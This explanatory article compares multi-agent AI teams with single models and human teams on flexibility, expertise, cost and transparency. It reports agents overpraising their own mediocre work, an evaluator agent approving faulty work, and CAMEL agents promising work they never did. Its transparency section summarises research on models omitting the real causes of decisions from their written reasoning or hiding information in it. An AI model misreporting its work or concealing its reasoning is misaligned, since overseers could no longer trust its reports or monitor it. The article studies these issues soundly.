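# Teams of role-specialised AI agents compared with one large model and with human teams: flexibility, expertise, cost and transparency

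## The three arrangements and the four criteria

A large language model ("model" for short) is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to produce text itself, one small piece at a time. Companies and researchers now give models whole jobs, such as writing a program or handling a batch of customer complaints. There are three arrangements for such a job: one general model does all of it, several AI agents divide it into roles such as planner, engineer and tester, or a team of people does it. The choice affects the quality of the result, its price, and how well anybody can find out afterwards why it came out as it did.

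### Models, agents and handoffs

A token is a small piece of text, either a short word or part of one. Models read and write in tokens, and their makers charge by the token. For Claude, Anthropic's family of models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*.

The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time: its instructions, the conversation so far, any added files, and its own earlier output. Beyond that, the model has only what it learned in training. Windows have become large, and Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives a limit of up to a million tokens for its flagship models, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. But the software resends the whole window at every turn, so a long job gets more expensive as it goes on. When the window is nearly full, the software has the model write a summary to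 replace the history, and details can be lost.

A model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are programs it can call by writing a request, for example to run code, search the web or open a page in a browser. The surrounding software carries out the request and puts the result into the context window, and the model continues from there. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a system that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A single agent does the whole job in one continuing context. An agent team is several agents, each with its own context, working on one job.

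Many teams have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the work, assigns the parts and combines the results. An agent that receives a part and reports back is a subagent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context. According to Anthropic, this context doesn't include the conversation so far or the files that the main agent has already read. The main agent writes a message describing the task, and the subagent works from that message and returns only a summary.

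A handoff is a message or document that one agent passes to the next in place of its full context. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses the word differently in its agent software, where a handoff transfers control of a conversation to another agent. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the receiving agent gets the entire history unless a developer filters it. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the term "agents as tools" for something closer to an orchestrator with subagents, in which a manager agent keeps the conversation and calls specialists for limited tasks.

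### One web application, built three ways

Suppose the manager of a village hall wants a booking page and has written a two-page specification. Visitors should be able to see the free hours, reserve one and receive a confirmation by email. A line on the second page requires that no two people can book the same hour.

A single agent keeps the specification and all its work in one context window. It writes a plan, creates the files, starts the application, reads the error messages and repairs what failed, all without a handoff. When it tests the booking form, the manager's line about double bookings is still in its context word for word, alongside every abandoned attempt. If a longer job outgrows the window, a summary made partway through could lose that line. The agent also judges its own work. Anthropic reports that in its experiments with long programming runs, agents tended to praise what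 they had produced even when a person could see that it was mediocre.

In an agent team, the orchestrator gives the specification to the planner, which returns a task list. The engineer starts from a fresh context containing its instructions and the task list. The team's design determines whether that context also includes the specification. If it doesn't, and the planner has shortened the line about double bookings to "let visitors reserve free hours", the engineer can complete every task on the list without implementing the rule. The engineer passes on the code and a short note, but not its failed attempts or its reasons. The tester tries the application in a browser and writes a bug report, which goes back to the engineer. The tester's narrow context has some value because it contains no arguments that the work is already good.

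Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, treat this partial view as a basic property that agent teams share with networks of computers that cooperate by exchanging messages. As a result, information gets lost between agents, and Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that critical details often disappear after several handoffs through an orchestrator.

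In a human team the planner reads the specification and then telephones the hall manager, because it doesn't cover cancellations. The engineer receives written tasks, but she can also open the specification, ask the planner over lunch, and remember the booking site she built last year. The tester knows what sort of mistake this engineer tends to make. Much of what passes between them never reaches a document, which makes it quick to exchange and hard to reconstruct later. What they learn also outlasts the job, whereas a new subagent starts fresh unless its designers have given it some form of stored memory. And somebody answers for the result: Willison names accountability as the key feature that remains unique to human staff. (The arrangements do mix. The engineer may well have an agent write most of her code.)

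Anthropic compared a single agent with a three-role team by having each build a program for making and playing retro video games from a one-sentence prompt. In the team, a planner expanded the prompt into a specification with sixteen features. A generator, acting as the engineer, built them one at a time, and an evaluator, acting as the tester, clicked through the running application as a user would. The agents communicated through files. Before each stretch of work, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as done, with 27 criteria for the level editor alone.

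The single agent's program looked plausible at first, but the game was broken because the characters on screen did not respond to input. The team's game was playable, though it had some rough physics and a wall that the player could not get past. The team also cost more than twenty times as much. The comparison illustrates the two arrangements well, but it is weak evidence about which is better, because it used only one prompt and the engineer who designed the team judged the results. The planner had also enlarged the job, so the two runs were not building the same thing.

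### What a role can mean

Every agent in that team ran on Claude. According to *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), the agents in most other teams also share one underlying model and differ only in their instructions, their tools and their place in the sequence. The planner, the engineer and the tester are then the same network, which the software runs several times with different input text.

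In the same paper, an agent is a triple, $n = (b, p, \tau)$, where $b$ is the underlying model, $p$ the instructions and $\tau$ the set of tools. The notation helps distinguish the different things people mean when they say an agent "has a role".

A role label, such as "you are a senior tester", changes only $p$, and only by naming an identity. It gives the agent no new information or tools.

A bound role has something of its own, such as tools, data, a procedure or permissions. Anthropic's evaluator had a browser, written criteria, and a threshold for each criterion below which the work failed. Labelling Claude a tester would not have been enough, since in early runs it found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Anthropic needed several rounds of reading the logs and rewriting the instructions before the evaluator graded reasonably. Permissions can bind a role more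 firmly than instructions do. For example, Claude Code has a built-in subagent for searching code, and the software denies it the tools for changing files, regardless of its instructions.

A role can also go to a different model, which changes $b$. Strictly, this is another kind of bound role, but it deserves separate treatment because a single agent can take over the tester's browser and checklist, but not what another network learned in training. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives a security reviewer and a test writer as examples of user-defined subagents, each with its own instructions, tool permissions and, optionally, model. A box marked "security reviewer" in a diagram could therefore stand for a change of instructions, tools or model, and a reader has to check the configuration to find out which.

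*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* proves that, under three conditions, a team of agents sharing one model produces the same distribution of transcripts as a single conversation that inserts each role's instructions when that role's turn comes. The tools must behave deterministically, the choice of the next step must depend only on the visible history and the tools' outputs, and the model must generate text by a fixed rule or with shared randomness. The proof also assumes that both versions read the same history at every step, which is not the case for a planner and an engineer who exchange only a task list. The advantages of a team on one model are therefore mostly separate contexts, separate permissions and the ability to run in parallel.

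An agent team also differs from a "mixture of experts", a single network in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that these "experts" perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. These sub-networks therefore have little in common with a planner or a tester.

### The four criteria

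A comparison of the arrangements needs criteria that somebody could test, and the four used here are flexibility, expertise, cost and transparency.

Flexibility covers the ability to handle a new task and the ability to keep working well when a part is replaced. A tester can check the first by giving the arrangement a job its designers did not have in mind, such as card payments for the village hall, and recording the success rate and the amount of reconfiguration needed. To check the second, the tester can replace one model, one set of instructions or one employee, change nothing else, and see whether the results are still as good. An arrangement could do well on one test and badly on the other.

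Expertise means accuracy on specialist work, and it has to be checked independently of what the worker claims. The check can use automated tests, a known correct answer, or graders from the profession who don't know which arrangement produced the work. Fluent use of a profession's vocabulary doesn't count. A test of whether a role adds expertise has to keep the model and tools the same with and without the role. Otherwise, an improvement that came from giving a tester agent a browser may be attributed to its role.

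The four components of cost are money, tokens, elapsed time and human attention, and they can move in opposite directions. Agents that work in parallel may finish sooner but use more tokens in total. Mieczkowski and colleagues measure the gain in elapsed time as a speedup, $S(N) = T(1)/T(N)$, the time one agent needs divided by the time a team of $N$ agents needs. A speedup of 2 means the team finishes in half the time, but it doesn't measure how much money or how many tokens the team uses. Human attention is the easiest component to overlook. It includes setting up the arrangement, writing the specification, approving actions and reviewing results. Anthropic's twentyfold difference compares the cost of two runs and excludes the rounds of work that went into making the evaluator usable.

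Transparency is harder to define because people use the word for at least three levels of success. Suppose the booking page goes live and two choirs turn up for the same hour.

The lowest level is a readable trace, meaning the recorded messages, tool calls and outputs of the run. A trace meets this standard if a person can use it alone to reconstruct who did what and in which order. Claude Code, for example, keeps a separate transcript for every subagent, though by default it deletes them after 30 days. Even a recorded trace can be hard to read. Anthropic says that in teams where agents react to one another's events, one alert can set off a cascade across five agents, and working out what happened then takes careful logging.

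The next level is correct failure attribution, which means finding the agent and the step that caused the wrong result. The planner may have dropped the rule about double bookings, or the engineer may have coded it wrongly and the tester never tried two reservations at once. To test attribution, one can take failed runs whose cause is known and count how often an investigator names the right agent and step. One can also correct the suspected step, run the job again and see whether the fault goes away.

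The highest level is faithfulness, the degree to which the stated reasons are the ones that produced the output. Suppose the planner's trace contains the sentence "the database will prevent double bookings, so the task list can omit them". Anyone can read that sentence, but it may not be the reason the rule disappeared. The term "black box" applies to this uncertainty.

An engineer at the company that runs a large model can print out every number in the network and every intermediate value of a calculation, but these numbers aren't labelled with what they mean. Herbst and colleagues explain that a single unit of the network often responds to several unrelated concepts, because the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions to keep them apart. Methods for separating these concepts exist, but applying them to every layer of a large model takes an enormous amount of computing. So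 a person can read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before its answer, but cannot directly read the computation that produced both the reasoning and the answer.

A model's written reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) cites a growing body of work in which models left the true causes of their decisions out of their written reasoning, both when experimenters had planted a cause and in more natural settings. In a typical test with a planted cause, experimenters add a hint to the question and, if the hint changes the answer, check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways this mismatch can happen. The model may produce its reasons after the fact, or the text may help the computation without describing it, or the text may carry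 information in a hidden code. The same paper finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results, but they measure and report faithfulness in different ways.

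## The case for a team of specialised agents

Advocates of agent teams first point to the limited context window of a single agent, which fills up with error messages and abandoned attempts on a long job. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) addresses this with a separation of concerns, in which each subagent has its own instructions, tools and line of search, so one subagent's early mistake doesn't misdirect the others.

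Agents can also work at the same time on parts of a task that don't depend on each other. One agent can write the village hall's confirmation email while another builds its booking calendar.

Advocates also value independent review, such as by a tester agent that hasn't read the engineer agent's reasoning. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026) describes five agents that criticise one another's work, and compares them to clinicians in a case conference.

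The argument from modularity comes from software engineering. If the planner agent always produces a task list in the same format, a developer can rewrite its instructions, test it alone or switch it to another model without changing the engineer and tester agents. Advocates expect faults to be easier to find for the same reason. Because each agent can run on a different model, a developer can also save money by using a cheaper one for the easy parts.

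Anthropic also argues more broadly, by analogy with human societies, that groups of agents should achieve more than single agents. It says societies became far more capable in the information age because people coordinate. The analogy is loose because people in a society know different things, while most agent teams consist of copies of the same network.

### CAMEL and ChatDev

The idea of agents with job titles became popular in 2023. In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) tried to remove the need for a person to keep a chatbot on course. The user supplied only an idea and two roles, for example a trading bot for the stock market, to be made by a stock trader and a Python programmer. One agent turned the idea into a specific task. Two copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, then played the trader and the programmer. The trader gave one instruction at a time and the programmer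 replied with a solution, until the trader declared the task finished or the conversation reached 40 messages. An optional critic, either an agent or a person, could choose between proposals.

These roles consisted of labels and rules of conversation, and much of the prompt told the agents to stay in role ("Never flip roles!"). Even so, in some of the recorded conversations the programmer started giving the orders. In others, an agent repeated the instructions it was given or promised work and never did it, or the two agents kept thanking each other and saying goodbye without ending the conversation.

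Li and colleagues then compared the pair's solutions with single answers from gpt-3.5-turbo on 100 tasks. In 453 responses, human judges preferred the pair's solution 76.3% of the time and the single answer 10.4% of the time. The pair had an advantage, because GPT-4, a stronger model, condensed each conversation into the solution that the judges read, while the single answer came straight from gpt-3.5-turbo in one attempt. GPT-4's editing may explain some of the preference.

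*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends the two-agent conversation into a small software company, with roles such as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester. A job passes through design, coding and testing. In each subtask, one agent instructs and another responds until two rounds in a row leave the code unchanged or they reach ten rounds. They pass only the agreed solution to the next phase, not the conversation that produced it. Before answering, the responding agent can ask for a missing detail, such as the exact name of a software library.

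To score the programs, Qian and colleagues multiplied three fractions:

$$\text{quality} = \text{completeness} \times \text{executability} \times \text{consistency}$$

Completeness is the share of programs without placeholder code, executability is the share that compile and run, and consistency is an automatic estimate of how closely the code matches the request in meaning. ChatDev scored 0.395 on the formula that combines these measures, against 0.142 for GPT-Engineer, a single agent that writes the whole program in one step. ChatDev used about three times as many tokens and took more than nine times as long. The formula doesn't measure whether the program works as its user wanted, so a game that starts but can't be played could still score well.

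When Qian and colleagues deleted the role descriptions from the agents' instructions, the score fell from 0.395 to 0.221, the largest drop from any single removal. This is weaker evidence for roles than it first appears, because the descriptions contained more than job titles. The programmer's description included a preference for graphical interfaces, which a single agent could also have been given. Without that preference, the programmer agent wrote programs that ran only from a command line.

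### MetaGPT's chain of documents

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, thought that conversation was the weak point of such teams, because information gets distorted as agents pass it on in free text. They replaced the chat with paperwork, modelled on the standard operating procedures of a software company. Each role must produce a document in a fixed format:

1. The product manager, which can search the web, turns the user's request into a product requirements document. It lists the goals, short descriptions of what users want to do, competing products and a pool of requirements.
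2. The architect turns the requirements into a system design, with a list of files, the data structures, the interfaces between parts and a diagram of the order in which the parts call one another.
3. The project manager divides the design into tasks, one for each code file.
4. The engineer writes the code, then writes and runs unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual functions. If a test fails, the engineer compares the error with the earlier documents and tries again, up to three times.
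5. The quality assurance (QA) engineer writes further tests and reviews the code for bugs.

The documents go into a shared pool. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs and starts only when all of them have arrived. The engineer can therefore read the requirements document as well as its own task. In the booking example, the engineer would have a second way to learn the rule about double bookings, provided the product manager had written it down.

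(The worked example in the paper's appendix mixes documents for a drawing app and a colour meter, so it shows the formats better than it shows one job going through.)

Hong and colleagues tested the effect of the roles by removing them. They rated each program's executability from 1 (doesn't work) to 4 (flawless) and counted the corrections a person had to make.

| Roles present | Lines of code | Cost | Human corrections | Executability (1–4) |
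|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer only | 83 | $0.915 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Engineer, product manager | 112 | $1.059 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | 143 | $1.204 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 205 | $1.251 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| All four | 191 | $1.385 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The full team cost about half as much again as the lone engineer and needed a quarter of the corrections. The trend is clear, but the figures are averages over only two tasks, and the test left out the QA engineer. Removing a role also removed the document it produced, so the team without an architect had no system design document either. Hong and colleagues didn't test having one agent write the requirements document, the system design and the task list, in that order, before coding. The table therefore supports writing a specification and a design first, but provides little evidence on whether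 separate agents should write them.

MetaGPT's headline result has a similar weakness. The system solved 85.9% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, at the first attempt. Hong and colleagues compared this with the 67% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4, a gap of almost 19 percentage points. But in their appendix, GPT-4 solved 81.2% on average when they called it directly and extracted the code from its reply with a simple text-matching rule, which reduces the gap to under five points.

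Most of the remaining gain comes from running the code. Hong and colleagues credit the engineer's cycle of testing and repair with 4.2 points on HumanEval. Without those points, the score would be about 81.7%, half a point above GPT-4 on its own, which is less than one problem out of 164. Each problem requires a single function, so a product manager or an architect has very little to do. A small effect of roles here doesn't rule out a larger one on bigger programs.

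Rankings of MetaGPT and ChatDev conflict on bigger programs. Hong and colleagues scored MetaGPT 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25 for average executability on seven tasks. Qian and colleagues used a much larger set of tasks and found that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. Each group ranked its own system first, using its own tasks and scoring, so neither ranking should be treated as settled.

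All three systems ran on models that are now several generations old. MetaGPT's results over its full set of 70 software tasks came from a version of GPT-4 with a context window of about 32,000 tokens, roughly a thirtieth of what Anthropic now lists for its flagship models. The lone engineer in the table scored 1.0, meaning complete failure, on tasks comparable to writing a Snake game. Dividing the work among agents may add much less when the model can write such a game unaided, and the 2023 results can't show how much less.

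### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's account of its research system, published in June 2025, makes the case for teams using newer models and a different kind of work, answering questions that need a lot of searching. A lead agent makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, because the software cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts several subagents, typically three to five, and gives each one a part of the question. The subagents search in parallel, judge what they find, and send back condensed results. The lead agent combines these and decides whether to start another round. At the end, a separate citation agent matches the report's claims to sources.

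In an internal Anthropic evaluation, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Anthropic illustrates the advantage with the task of finding all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The team split the companies among subagents and found the answer, while the single agent worked through them one search at a time and failed. This task suits a team especially well because each company can be looked up independently.

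The 90% figure is a relative gain, and Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores. It could mean a rise from 40% to 76% or from 10% to 19%.

Anthropic also reports that its teams use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat with a model. A single agent uses about four times as many as a chat, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent ($15/4 = 3.75$). This difference matters for explaining the 90.2%, because on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic found that the number of tokens used alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2% does not come from a comparison at equal computation, so it leaves open whether a single agent would do as well with the same number of tokens.

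The gain in speed is easier to attribute to the team arrangement. Running subagents in parallel, and letting each use several tools at once, cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. The lead agent still has to wait for the slowest subagent in each round, and it can't redirect the others while it waits.

The subagents in this design are hardly specialised by profession. They all search, each on the piece of the question it was given. People also had to tune the division of labour a good deal. Early versions started 50 subagents for a simple question. When the lead agent gave short instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. In response, Anthropic made the lead agent give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and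 sources, and clear boundaries.

Anthropic itself advised against using teams for work in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and it considered most programming a poorer fit. In an October 2026 article on when to fold subagents into the main agent, it went further and recommended using fewer subagents and letting one agent load instructions and tools as it needs them, because this can improve quality and reduce cost and delay.

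### Eighty clinical tasks at once

The largest reported saving from an agent team comes from Mount Sinai, a hospital and medical school in New York. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave four models batches of 5 to 80 small tasks. The tasks included finding the right abstract in a collection of cancer research, extracting particular fields from a hospital discharge note, and calculating a drug dose. Each task had one correct answer, and a program checked the models' responses.

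In the team, an orchestrator sent each task to its own worker, which had one tool and saw only that task. The single agent had all the tools and up to ten turns per task, but it received the entire batch in one context. With 80 tasks, it had to handle 80 unrelated requests in one growing conversation.

Averaged over the four models, the team's accuracy fell from 90.6% with 5 tasks to 65.3% with 80, while the single agent's fell from 73.1% to 16.6%. These averages are harder to interpret because two of the weaker models often failed to return any valid answer for large batches. The strongest model, GPT-4.1-mini, gives the clearest comparison. The team and the single agent both scored 96% with 5 tasks, but with 80 the team scored 91.4% and the single agent 33.9%.

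For GPT-4.1-mini, the single agent used 3.9 million tokens on a batch of 80 and the team used 60,000, a factor of 65. The reason is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that each task adds $c$ tokens to the conversation and takes one turn. Because every turn resends the whole window, turn $k$ costs $kc$ tokens, and a batch of $N$ tasks costs

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} kc = \frac{cN(N+1)}{2}$$

With a fresh context for each task, the batch uses only $cN$ tokens. Going from 5 tasks to 80 should multiply the single agent's tokens by 216 and the team's by 16. The measured factors were about 156 and 16. The model is crude, because real tasks take several turns and carry some fixed instructions, but it accounts for most of the gap between the single agent and the team without referring to roles.

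Time followed a similar pattern. At 5 tasks the team took about three times as long as the single agent, because the orchestrator and the separate calls add a fixed overhead, but at 80 tasks the single agent took almost three times as long as the team.

Mount Sinai's press release, *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care*, attributes the result to "specialized" agents. In the paper, Klang and colleagues more carefully credit the partitioning of tasks, and the study's design supports that explanation. They didn't test a plain program that gives the 80 tasks one at a time to the same general agent, with all three tools and a fresh context for each. The tie at 5 tasks suggests that, for GPT-4.1-mini at least, this arrangement would do about as well as the team. The study is good evidence for splitting up a batch of unrelated jobs, but not for the claim that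 a dosing specialist calculates doses better than a generalist.

Whether a team saves tokens also depends on the alternative. It does when it replaces one very long conversation, but a single question doesn't require one. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) reports that agent systems used more than ten times as many tokens and took more than twice as long, for modest gains in accuracy.

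### Checking, replaceable parts and cheap models

Qian and colleagues also measured ChatDev's programs after each phase, which gives a rare view of what separate checking adds. The share of programs that ran rose from 74% before review to 81% after the reviewer's comments and 88% after the tester's. Over the same two phases, the share without placeholder code fell from 62.5% to 56%. The overall score therefore hardly changed after review, from 0.369 to 0.372, and then rose to 0.395 after testing.

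Unlike the reviewer, the tester had the error messages from running the program. MetaGPT shows that such feedback can help without a second agent. When Hong and colleagues let the engineer run and repair its own code, the number of corrections people had to make fell from 2.25 to 0.83 per program. A tester agent may still catch errors that the engineer would excuse, as Anthropic found with its game-making team. But an experiment on whether separate checking helps has to give the author the same tools as the checker.

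The medical evidence has the same problem. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, reports that single agents invented content in 8–15% of outputs, and that cross-checking between agents brought the rate close to zero. But the cross-checking was combined with retrieval, in which the system looks up reference documents before it answers, so the drop can't be attributed to cross-checking alone. The experiments also used synthetic or hand-picked cases.

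The best test of replaceable parts goes against the simple version of the argument for them. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) covers 2,400 real patients with one of four abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis, and divides diagnosis into gathering information, interpreting it and naming the disease. Teams generally did better than single agents. But a team built from the best available component for each step scored well on the intermediate steps and still reached the right diagnosis in only 67.7% of cases, against 77.4% for a top team. A component's own score evidently doesn't show how well the next one can use its output.

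Anthropic found that small changes to the lead agent in its research system unpredictably changed how the subagents behaved. A developer can quickly swap one agent's model, but then has to test the whole team again. Working on one part in isolation can also be awkward. Hong and colleagues report that it is difficult to interrupt a particular agent in MetaGPT or restart from a chosen point.

Some evidence supports using cheap models in a team, provided they are given procedures to follow. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* tested whether models could spot the warning signs that a headache has a dangerous cause. Splitting the work among agents helped reliably only when the agents were also given clinical guidelines, and small and medium-sized models gained the most from this combination. A guideline is a procedure, so these agents had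 bound roles. Anthropic's mixture of Opus and Sonnet is also encouraging, but the company compared it with a single Opus agent. Comparing it with an all-Opus team would show how much quality is lost by using cheaper subagents.

The evidence is therefore strongest for separate contexts and parallel work, on jobs that split into independent pieces. It is much weaker for the idea that giving agents specialised roles improves their work. Simple experiments could test this idea by having a single agent write all of MetaGPT's documents in one conversation, do the clinical tasks in turn with a fresh context each time, or do research with the whole team's token budget. If single agents did as well as the teams, developers could keep the documents, the fresh contexts and the larger budget, and drop the roles.

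## The case for one general model

Critics of agent teams argue that details get lost when one agent hands work to another. Agents that work separately also make separate decisions, which may not fit together. A fixed role can keep an agent from using a tool or file that it turns out to need. Developers built teams partly to get around short context windows and unreliable models, so teams become less necessary as models improve. These critics would give one capable agent all the tools and add a second agent only when measurements show a need for it.

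### Cognition's argument of June 2025

The best-known statement of this view is *Don't Build Multi-Agents* by Yan (2025), a founder of Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin. Yan looks at a common design in which an agent splits a job into parts, gives them to subagents and combines the results.

His example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies through the gaps between green pipes. One subagent has to build a moving background with pipes, and the other a bird that can move up and down. The first misunderstands its task and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. The last agent then has to combine two parts that were each built on a misunderstanding.

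Yan's first principle is that agents should share their full traces, not just individual messages. He argues that giving every subagent a copy of the original request is not enough, because in real use the user and the main agent have usually exchanged several messages, and the main agent may have opened files before it divided the job. Any detail from those messages or files could change how a subagent should interpret its part.

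Even with full traces, two subagents working at the same time can't see what the other is doing, so the bird and the background may both satisfy the request but have different visual styles. Yan's second principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results". In the village hall's application, if nobody specifies a time zone, the agent building the calendar might store times in local time while the agent writing the confirmation email assumes universal time. In a British summer, the email would then give visitors a time one hour too late.

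Yan would rule out by default any design that breaks one of these principles. The simplest design that follows both is a single agent working in one continuous context. For tasks too long for the context window, he suggests adding another model to compress the history into key details, events and decisions. He says this is hard to get right, and Cognition has trained a small model for it. The suggestion weakens his contrast with teams, because passing on a compressed history is also a handoff, even when the same agent receives it. But only one agent acts at a time, so the design still avoids conflicts between parallel decisions.

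The essay draws on the company's trial and error and contains no measurements. Its best evidence is a design that programming tools tried and mostly gave up. In 2024 large models were bad at writing edits in the exact format the software needed, so many tools had a large model describe the change and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often misread slight ambiguities in the description. As models improved, developers went back to having one model decide on the edit and make it. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), an account of a later session with Yan, compares such handoffs to the game of telephone.

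Yan accepted that people handle these conflicts well, since two engineers whose changes clash can talk until they agree. He thought agents in 2025 couldn't do this reliably, but expected them to become able to as single agents got better at communicating with people.

### Cognition's revision of April 2026

Ten months later Cognition was running several multi-agent designs itself, and Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, narrowed the claim. He now argues that extra agents help when they contribute analysis and only one agent writes. He still regards loose networks of negotiating agents as mostly a distraction. Large teams of agents have built a web browser and a C compiler in public demonstrations, but he points out that most software lacks the simple test of success that those jobs have.

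One of Cognition's designs pairs Devin with a reviewing agent. In each set of changes that Devin submits, the reviewer finds an average of two bugs, about 58% of which are severe. The pairing works best when the reviewer has seen none of Devin's context, which is an exception to Yan's first principle. Yan gives two reasons. The reviewer has to work backward from the code, so it can question an instruction that Devin accepted, such as a user's request for something insecure. It also has a short context, and models make worse decisions as their context grows, an effect known as context rot. Devin then uses its fuller knowledge of the job to decide which reported bugs to fix.

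Cognition doesn't report the number of false alarms. It also doesn't report how many of the bugs Devin would have found by checking the code in its own full context, so the figures don't measure how much the separate reviewer adds.

A second design has a cheap, fast model do the work and consult a stronger one when it gets stuck. Cognition tried this with its own SWE-1.5 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, and the results were disappointing because SWE-1.5 was bad at judging when to ask for help and what to ask. When the answer depended on a file that SWE-1.5 hadn't opened, Sonnet 4.5 tended to make up a theory instead of telling SWE-1.5 to open the file. This illustrates the objection that a narrow role cuts an agent off from information it needs. Sending Sonnet 4.5 the whole context helped, as did asking it broad questions such as "what should I do?".

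The same arrangement worked well between strong models from different companies. One might be better at debugging and another at writing tests, so consulting the second added an ability the first lacked.

Devin can now also act as a manager that splits a large job among other Devins, which goes beyond the single-writer pattern. Yan reports that the manager gave overly detailed instructions about code it had little context on, and wrote them as if the other agents had the same context it did. Those agents didn't pass on discoveries that affected one another's work. Cognition has reduced each problem but hasn't eliminated any of them. Yan described the same communication failures in 2025, and he still holds that diagnosis but no longer advises against multi-agent systems in general.

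### Skills: a specialist's instructions without a second agent

A single agent can still make use of specialist procedures. It does so through skills, which are files of instructions that it loads only when the task calls for them. Cognizant's *Agent Skills in Neuro San* (2026) and Cloudflare's *Agent Skills* describe much the same mechanism. In the village hall example it would work as follows:

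1. A developer creates a folder for a skill called "test-booking-forms". Its main file starts with the name and a one-line description, "how to test a page that takes reservations". The full instructions follow, including a step that tries two reservations for the same hour. The folder can also hold reference documents, templates and small programs.
2. When the agent starts, the software puts only the names and descriptions of the available skills into its context.
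3. The agent writes the booking page. When it is ready to test, the model compares the task with the descriptions and calls a tool to load the skill that fits.
4. The full instructions enter the context window. If they mention another file in the folder, the agent can open it at that point.
5. The same agent continues, with the specification, the code and its failed attempts still in context.

Loading skills only when they are needed can save many tokens. Suppose an agent has ten skills of 2,000 tokens each. Putting them all in its instructions would add 20,000 tokens to every turn. Including only a 30-token description of each adds 300, and loading one skill brings the total to 2,300. Developers can do the same with tools, giving the agent short descriptions and letting it load a tool's full definition when needed.

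Step 3 is the weak point because choosing the right skill depends on its description, and ClickHouse's *Skills* warns that vague descriptions lead to wrong choices. If the agent never loads the testing skill, it may never try two reservations at once, whereas a tester agent with a fixed place in the sequence always runs. A skill also can't provide a fresh context. Anthropic still recommends subagents for keeping exploratory work out of the main conversation, restricting tools and sending easy tasks to cheaper models.

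### Anthropic's advice of October 2026

In Anthropic's *Building agents* (22 October 2026), Diane Sarkis advises large companies to consider merging many of their subagents into one agent with skills. Typically, each department has built its own agent and a central group has added an orchestrator above them. The resulting design copies the company's organisation chart, a tendency software engineers call Conway's law.

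Sarkis describes several problems with dividing work among specialised agents. Details get lost between agents, and companies end up with hundreds of overlapping subagents that nobody in particular owns. Each department adds a sentence to the shared instructions until the rules conflict, and tests only its own part. One company with about a dozen specialist subagents dealing with customers struggled to keep a consistent voice.

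Several of these problems come more from departments than from agents. With a single agent, the same departments could still write hundreds of overlapping skills or fill its instructions with conflicting rules, so someone would still have to be responsible for the whole system.

Anthropic gives three reasons for preferring one agent. First, an agent that has seen every earlier result can connect them, while an orchestrator has only summaries. Second, loading skills on demand keeps the context window from filling up, which used to be a main reason for dividing work among agents. Third, the company's models since Opus 4.5 can do far more than most teams expected. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its more advanced models. Part of that cut came from moving material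 into skills and tools that load on demand, so the figure doesn't measure model improvement alone.

In Anthropic's comparisons at several companies, one agent with skills frequently produced better work than either a team of subagents or an agent with everything in one long prompt, often at lower cost and with less delay. Anthropic reports that one customer compared its team with a single agent and found that the single agent ran roughly twice as fast. The article doesn't name the customers or give quality scores, and the customer's result covers only running time. Anthropic sells the model, and its commercial interest in this advice is mixed. It charges by the token and a leaner design uses fewer tokens, but the advice also encourages customers to rely on its more capable models. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German summary, calls the article partly advertising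 because it points readers to Anthropic's migration tools.

Anthropic keeps subagents for three situations:

- A single agent measurably gets worse because its context is too full.
- Several tasks can run in parallel, each in a fresh context that the software can throw away afterwards.
- A single agent struggles to pick the right tool, or its instructions conflict.

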